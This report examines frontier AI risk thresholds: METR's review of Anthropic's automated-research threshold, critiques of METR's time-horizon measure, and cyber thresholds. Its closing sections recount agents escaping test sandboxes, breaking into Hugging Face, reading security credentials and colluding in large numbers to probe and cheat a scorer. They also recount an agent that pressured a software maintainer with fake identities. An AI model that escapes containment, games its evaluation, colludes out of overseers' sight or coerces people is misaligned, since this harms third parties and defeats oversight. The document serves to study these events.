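Version 3.0 also introduced regular risk reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's analysis of automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of models, but METR considered the answers weak evidence because of the sample and the wording and coarseness of the questions. METR also objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration before full automation.

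In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", although its best task-based tests had saturated, as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Models now scored too near the top of these tests for the results to distinguish between them. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

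The public report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

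METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Setting the threshold at exactly 2 was a problem because a difference of 0.03, far smaller than the uncertainty, determined whether the answer was "not yet" or "yes".

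### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a larger study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

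The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR judged overall, partly from the interviews and internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for that share and that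 Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some employees put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long.

If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 2, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so the actual pace is only about 1.7 times the pace without AI. On a strict reading, the policy also requires the actual pace to be double the pace without AI. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would then have to reach about 2.7 times the old one. That is within the range that would not have surprised METR, but well above its central estimate.

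Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny notes that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

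The explanation for the redactions is reasonable, but this kind of threshold will remain hard for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a model can measure its time horizon, but only the company has the figures that show how fast its research is going, and those are among its most valuable secrets.

### A rival explanation

The index would also have risen faster if Anthropic had been late to adopt a technique that worked. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this speed-up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this view, each company had one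 speed-up from the same technique, at different times.

This is possible given METR's figures. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4, and it thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the change in late 2025. METR suggested that the figure might be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

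If the change is a delayed gain from reasoning training, Anthropic's progress should continue at a faster but steady pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI is driving the change, the pace should keep rising as the models get better. A year of data since October 2025 is too little to distinguish the two explanations with much confidence, especially as scores are nearing the maximum on the benchmarks.

### The warning to investors in November 2026

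As it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors in a filing at the start of November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and wrote in a personal capacity.

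To meet the policy's threshold, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling, so a forecast is enough, even if the company doesn't attribute the ability to any model it has released.

A company might not admit that its model had crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz expected that if a model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. If the model was obviously risky but had not technically crossed the threshold, Mowshowitz expected the laboratory to act as if it had. Anthropic has had less reason to ignore a crossing since February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to pause.

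### Whether long tasks are enough for research

The doubled pace does not show that models can do research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

The ability to carry out long tasks does not seem to be enough to replace a researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours on software tasks, yet Anthropic judged that it could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. This judgement was partly subjective and concerned one model, so it is only modest evidence that time horizons overstate a model's ability to replace researchers.

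A model needs less capability to speed up AI research than to replace the researchers. People can supply the ideas while models do the engineering, and many small gains may matter as much as one large one.

Models that take over more of the research may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. For that reason, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence at this level.

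### A domain, a general ability or an outcome

The replacement condition is a domain threshold because it concerns one kind of work. It also requires substantial autonomy, since a model that replaced every researcher would have to work without anyone directing it.

Dramatic acceleration is harder to classify as domain-specific or general, because the cause must lie in one field, AI research, but the effect is a rise in capabilities of every kind. Anthropic measures the pace at which a whole company, with its staff, chips and models, produces better AI. The same model could therefore meet the condition at a company with plenty of chips and fail to meet it at a company with few. Testers cannot establish whether a model meets the condition by examining it before release.

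Even if the condition is met only after research has sped up, it can still give early warning of what later models will be able to do. It would miss a model that was dangerous for reasons other than speeding up research. It would also never be triggered by a pace of 1.8 times the baseline, although two years at that pace would bring more than three and a half years of ordinary progress. METR notes that the condition could raise a false alarm if Anthropic's earlier pace had been unusually slow, or if its models had improved on benchmarks but not at much else.

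METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the line, yet at the start of November Anthropic still described the threshold as one that it might soon meet. If they had crossed it, the three and a half months in between would have contained about seven months of progress at the old pace. The threshold includes the word "expect" so that a forecast can trigger it, which is meant to prevent such delays, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a forecast it has not made.

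Anthropic says in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. The two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was one such threshold, but the current version of the policy has no threshold stated in hours.

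## METR's time horizon and how far it carries across kinds of work

A developer that wanted to state a threshold in hours again would probably use METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of the length of tasks a model can complete by itself. METR introduced it in March 2025. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of rising horizons helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure can serve as a general autonomy threshold only if success at those tasks predicts success at other work.

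### From timed tasks to a curve

METR produces a time horizon in four steps:

1. It pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the model. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. A task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, inside software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
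3. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

The equation for the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by 2^b. When t equals h, (t/h)^b is 1 and P is one half.

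For example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so (25/137)^b must equal 1/4. Taking logarithms gives b = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.8. With this b and h = 137 minutes, the formula predicts a success rate for any task length.

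| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| About 30 seconds | 99% |
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On this curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about half a minute, roughly 280 times shorter than its 50% horizon. That figure illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a finding about GPT-5. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it does not think it can measure them. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and time. One broken task could also change the result substantially. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have risen together.

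The bottom row matters more for misuse, because a criminal can often tolerate failed attempts. Repeating a task helps much less, however, than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts, a 9% chance of completing a week's work would give about a 60% chance of at least one success in ten tries. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects which tasks a model can do at all.

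### What the hours refer to

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, because METR uses human completion time to measure difficulty. Many people misread it as how long an agent can run before it fails. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. An agent that runs all weekend has not necessarily shown a long horizon, since it may have spent the time repeatedly failing at one small task.

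The human used for comparison is also a newcomer. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, so neither the person nor the model needs to know a project's history. Someone who already knows the code would finish sooner. METR therefore suggests treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer, and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

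### How the figures changed in 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes (95% confidence interval 68 to 281) to 214 minutes (117 to 480), while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes (170 to 729). A company with a three-hour threshold would have found GPT-5 below it in December and above it in January, although the model had not changed. METR points out that most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, which is a fair defence of the measurement but doesn't help a company whose rule depends on the central estimate.

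The pace of growth depends on the period and the tasks as well.

| Period | Tasks | Time for the 50% horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days |

METR attributes the faster growth on the newer tasks to a slightly different mix of task difficulties, which lowered old models' scores and raised recent ones'. It had no rigid rule for choosing tasks, and it says the exercise showed how important it is to define which tasks the measure is meant to represent.

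By May the strongest models were becoming too capable for the collection to measure well. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, METR published a replacement collection in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

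Growth on this scale surprised people who follow the measure closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra of METR recalls forecasting early in the year that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12. A working week is about 40 hours, so by November the leading models were close to the top of Cotra's range. (The November figure comes from different tasks, so the comparison is loose.)

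The week-long figure rests on weaker human data than the earlier ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January collection, and had relied on estimates for the other 26. Human times in the November collection are mostly estimates too, because timing four experts on a week-long task takes a month of skilled labour, and some of them will fail. The time horizon is attractive mainly because it ties a model's score to measured human performance, but at the lengths that now matter it relies increasingly on estimates of that performance.

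### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also tested models on work with no answer key. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI that METR's researchers might use. The researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

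Models are getting better at this kind of work, though. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is hard to predict how fast models will improve at such tasks because there are few of them. Matt Putz of METR called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

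One likely cause of the gap is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to arrive and still be disputed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found recent acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that capabilities may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. METR similarly limited its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic to well-specified tasks.

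This matters for a threshold because METR's standard tasks have the features that make training easy, a clear goal and a program to score the result. A developer that trains heavily on such tasks will raise its models' time horizons faster than their ability at messier work, even if it isn't trying to game the measure.

### Horizons outside software

METR does not claim that its software time horizon applies to all work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If they doubled every 3.6 months, the software pace, they would reach today's software horizon in about nineteen months to two years.

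In some fields, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for models. This is a more serious problem than a field lagging by a known amount, which a threshold writer could correct for. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people took was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite this case and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

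In the formula, a weak relation between task length and difficulty means a very small b and a nearly flat curve. At b = 0.1, for example, the 80% horizon would be shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. A 50% horizon could still be calculated for such a field, but it would be almost no help in predicting which tasks the model could do. A general autonomy threshold needs length to predict difficulty in fields beyond software, and the evidence so far is that it often doesn't.

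### Success rates inside the companies

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers work that OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that in October the agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Even within technical work at a single AI company, the success rate for one kind of task was about three times that for another.

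A success rate of 46% at two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. METR puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, more than ten times as long. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at a success rate of 80%. Naam, an author and investor, compared company data with estimates of METR's horizon and found the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which would put the METR-based estimates at about nine hours and six hours.

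Part of this gap arises because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than using horizons METR had measured. METR and OpenAI probably also time tasks differently. METR times newcomers, while a company is likely to think of how long a task would take its own staff, who know the systems and work faster. A job that counts as a day in METR's collection may count as an afternoon inside OpenAI, even if the model does equally well at both. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the models, and if they try harder ones as the models improve, the success rate will understate the improvement.

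These objections probably do not account for a factor of 33, and METR's own research is consistent with Naam's. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. For example, a colleague might refuse to merge code that passes every test.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based trend implied. If so, no fixed correction would work. However, if GPT-5's value of b also holds for OpenAI's tasks, the published rise in success rate from 23% to 46% at a fixed length means that the 50% horizon grew about 3.6-fold in seven months. It would then have doubled roughly every four months, which is close to METR's pace. Both findings could be right, because they cover different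 months and different success thresholds. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks while still failing at a persistent share of easy ones, which would raise the 50% horizon faster than the 80% one.

Epoch AI ran a more direct test, using tasks from its own research and operations and having staff grade the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on models to check their own work.

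Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Epoch is one small organisation, and an employee's standard is demanding, so the study gives no reason to think that either model is weak. It does suggest that two models with the same summary score can differ a lot at a particular job, and the time horizon is also a summary score.

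### Re-analyses of METR's data

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from METR's public data. They found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

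The correction matters less for thresholds today because it mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new and old methods give nearly the same results. The statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth, and they find that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across METR's software tasks as a whole.

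Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant. They studied tasks of up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way beyond that. There might be another stretch where difficulty barely rises, so that a model that can manage two days' work can almost manage two weeks'. A threshold at the far end of such a stretch would give very little lead time. Difficulty might equally rise steeply, so that horizons stall for a year and the threshold is reached only after people have stopped expecting it.

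*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November analysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), examines METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats each estimate as exact, although many come from a few attempts or an expert's guess. METR also leaves out failed attempts. A task that two people finish in an hour and two others abandon counts as a one-hour task, which makes it look easier than it is. Counting the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between workers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

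Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the measured task times would then be too short by an amount that grows with difficulty. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

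Lewis (2026) raises a more basic doubt in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but Lewis argues that it cannot show how much better, because a small step in score might be a huge step in ability or a trivial one. METR addresses this problem by using human time, which has real units. This only partly works, because the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that equal steps in time are not equal steps in ability.

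### When the tasks run out

The time horizon is most reliable when a model succeeds at many tasks and fails at many others, because the curve then has points on both sides of the 50% mark. When a model passes nearly every task, the 50% point depends on a handful of failures, some of which may come from faulty tasks, and on technical choices in fitting the curve.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) acknowledges that the results became more sensitive to modelling assumptions as the tasks became too easy for newer models. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

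*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives an extreme example of how much a horizon estimate can depend on the choice of tasks. It measures a related quantity, how long a problem Astra can solve without writing out any reasoning. Astra scored perfectly or nearly so on ten of the shorter benchmarks, and the collection had few long tasks, so the fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The analysts then added ten imaginary benchmarks of two to 96 hours and assumed, reasonably, that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate for the same model fell to about 19 minutes.

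METR has responded to this problem by building longer tasks, and the November collection shows that it can. But models' horizons now double in less than four months, and long tasks take a while to write and even longer to time. A threshold set well above current horizons may therefore be beyond what anyone can measure when a model reaches it. Between May and November 2026, this was true of any threshold above 16 hours.

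### Putting a horizon into a threshold

A threshold defined only as "a horizon of 100 hours" leaves a developer largely free to choose how the horizon is measured. The rule has to specify the set of tasks, the success rate and the tester, and it should also specify how much effort the tester must put into bringing out the model's ability. When METR switched to different testing software, the measured horizon of OpenAI's o3 on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR thought the old software had probably brought out slightly more of the model's ability. Even an honest developer could get a result below the threshold because of its testing software and not notice.

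The developer also needs a timely measurement of its model's time horizon. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no published horizon. A company that relied on the chart could therefore have no measurement for its own model, and would then have to run the tests itself or pay someone else to run them.

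A developer can use the known errors to estimate how large a safety margin it needs. Suppose it thinks the danger begins at a horizon of 460 hours and wants at least one doubling's warning, about 3.6 months. Without any error, it could set the threshold at 230 hours. If the measured horizon might be too low by a factor of 2.3, it has to divide by 2.3 as well and set the threshold at 100 hours. It would then get nearly eight months' warning if the measurement was right, and about a year if the measurement was too high by the same factor. In both cases, it would spend several extra months applying strict safeguards to models that are, as far as anyone knows, harmless.

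A margin of this kind does not fix the difference between fields. On most of the evidence here, a software horizon overstates what a model can do in messy work, so a threshold based on it will tend to give false alarms about harms that involve persuading people, judging an unclear situation or handling physical equipment. Misses are more likely where a model has unusual skill in one field, where a single lucky success is enough, or where the tester has not brought out the model's full ability. As with OpenAI's tests of long-range autonomy, a low result is therefore better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than a high result is that it has one.

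METR's own practice is more cautious than applying a simple cut-off. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* used the horizon to assess the risk from an OpenAI coding model in three stages. METR checked whether the model fitted the historical trend, extended the trend forward, and compared the predicted abilities with specific accounts of how a model might cause a catastrophe. Some of METR's checks relied on OpenAI's assurances about the model. The first two stages rely mainly on the horizon. The third requires someone to judge how long the task of causing a given catastrophe would be, and how closely that task resembles the ones METR set.

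## Cyber: OpenAI's Astra and the agents that left their test environments

Cyberattack is the harm covered by frontier safety frameworks that is closest to METR's tasks, because those tasks already include cybersecurity work. It is also the field with the most real damage to compare thresholds against. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company's systems during a test, and OpenAI's top cyber threshold was triggered for the first time four weeks later.

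### Autonomy inside the cyber levels

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High for cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. There are also two routes to Critical:

1. The model finds flaws and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about.)
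2. The model devises and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

A chat model that doubled the output of every skilled hacker would fall short of Critical, because a person would be guiding each step. OpenAI's Fouad Matin made a similar point in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), calling models' "ability to work for extended periods of time" the "forcing function" behind the rising risk.

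Like the Critical level for biology, the Critical level for cyber is therefore a domain threshold that also requires a good deal of general autonomy. Using a general autonomy threshold instead would mainly change the classification of agents that can work for a long time but are only moderately good at hacking.

At High, OpenAI must secure the model's weights, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development on the same terms as for AI self-improvement.

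### The summer of 2026

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cyber |
| 26 May | An agent in a training run gains internet access that OpenAI had not given it |
| 8 July | OpenAI resumes cyber tests after an outage caused by agents, and agents reach the internet again |
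| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team notices unusual activity and connects it to the break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
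| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and announces limits on access |

Two models, neither of them Astra, were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Most of the activity came from a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running Sol also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had rated Sol High and had designated no model Critical before Astra, so the research model was either rated below Critical or unrated.

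OpenAI (2026) says it deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It reduced their refusals, ran them without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber work, and left off the alignment safeguards it uses for long-running models in deployment. It did intend to keep the agents off the internet, but they got around that restriction.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

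No human directed the agents to do this. OpenAI had set them a benchmark of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how many agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to cheat the automatic scorer, and how they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers by a shortcut but expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for shortcuts, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

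### A correct alarm before release

The case that the domain threshold worked rests on Astra. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence while the model was still unreleased, and further testing confirmed the finding within a month. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones. Astra did far better than Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

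In response to the alarm, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. It also told the US government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The threshold was not the only cause of the slowdown, though. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it was meant to harden its research systems. OpenAI cites both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing its training more broadly. Without the break-in, the threshold would probably have had a smaller effect.

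A domain trigger has the advantage that restrictions can target the specific danger. OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but to limit its advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. People who wanted Astra for non-cyber work, such as rebuilding a firm's accounts, would not have to wait for that programme. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more often. In a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

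Even when a developer correctly judges a model to be dangerous, the resulting safeguards can wrongly flag many harmless tasks. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that a ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API simply stops.

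Security specialists disagreed about how much the decision was worth. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, quotes Nick Mo of Ridge Security as saying that openly available models already have similar abilities and that limiting access makes things harder for legitimate users. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security objected that the companies had warned about the need for safeguards for more than a year without adopting them. Strand's objection does more damage to the case for thresholds in general, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough.

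### Harm from models below Critical

The finding about Astra came nearly four weeks after the worst of the break-in and more than ten weeks after an agent first gained unauthorised internet access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counts at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in the three weeks before the announcement. If the Critical threshold was meant to prevent incidents like these, it failed to do so.

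OpenAI could answer that the framework wasn't meant for incidents like this. It is aimed at harm on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the Hugging Face incident was nowhere near that. This is a fair defence of the threshold. But OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", and agents that can get into a company's servers to investigate a test scorer could presumably get into more important systems too.

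A second complication is that the High threshold gave about five months' notice before July. OpenAI had been releasing models under High safeguards since February, and the framework's entry for that level described the problem roughly accurately when it warned about models that could evade sandboxes and monitoring.

The misuse safeguards attached to High applied to release, and the misalignment safeguards applied to large-scale internal use, but OpenAI was testing these models. Its monitoring at the time concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs. OpenAI later found that the safeguards on its released products, which it had switched off for the test, would have prevented the incident.

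With any threshold based on ability, nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone tests the model. A good test brings out everything the model can do, which often means removing the safeguards. The model is then most capable and least restrained during the test, before the result can trigger any precautions.

The obvious remedy is to assume, before testing a model, that it will reach the capability threshold. OpenAI did something like this in December 2025, when it said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. By July, it would have been safer to assume that each new model could reach Critical.

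The research model, or a large group of its agents, may already have met the Critical definition. The agents found unknown flaws and carried out a new attack on a real company, Hugging Face, with no human guiding them. That looks a lot like the second route, although it is debatable whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target. The other difficulty is that no single agent did all of this. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR concluded that they reached milestones they could not have reached separately. Testing one agent at a time would have understated what the group could do, which would be a failure of elicitation rather than of the threshold's wording.

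### Claude Mythos 5 in the UK institute's test

Two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not have to escape the test environment to get online.

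Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations, though AISI has found no evidence of actual harm.

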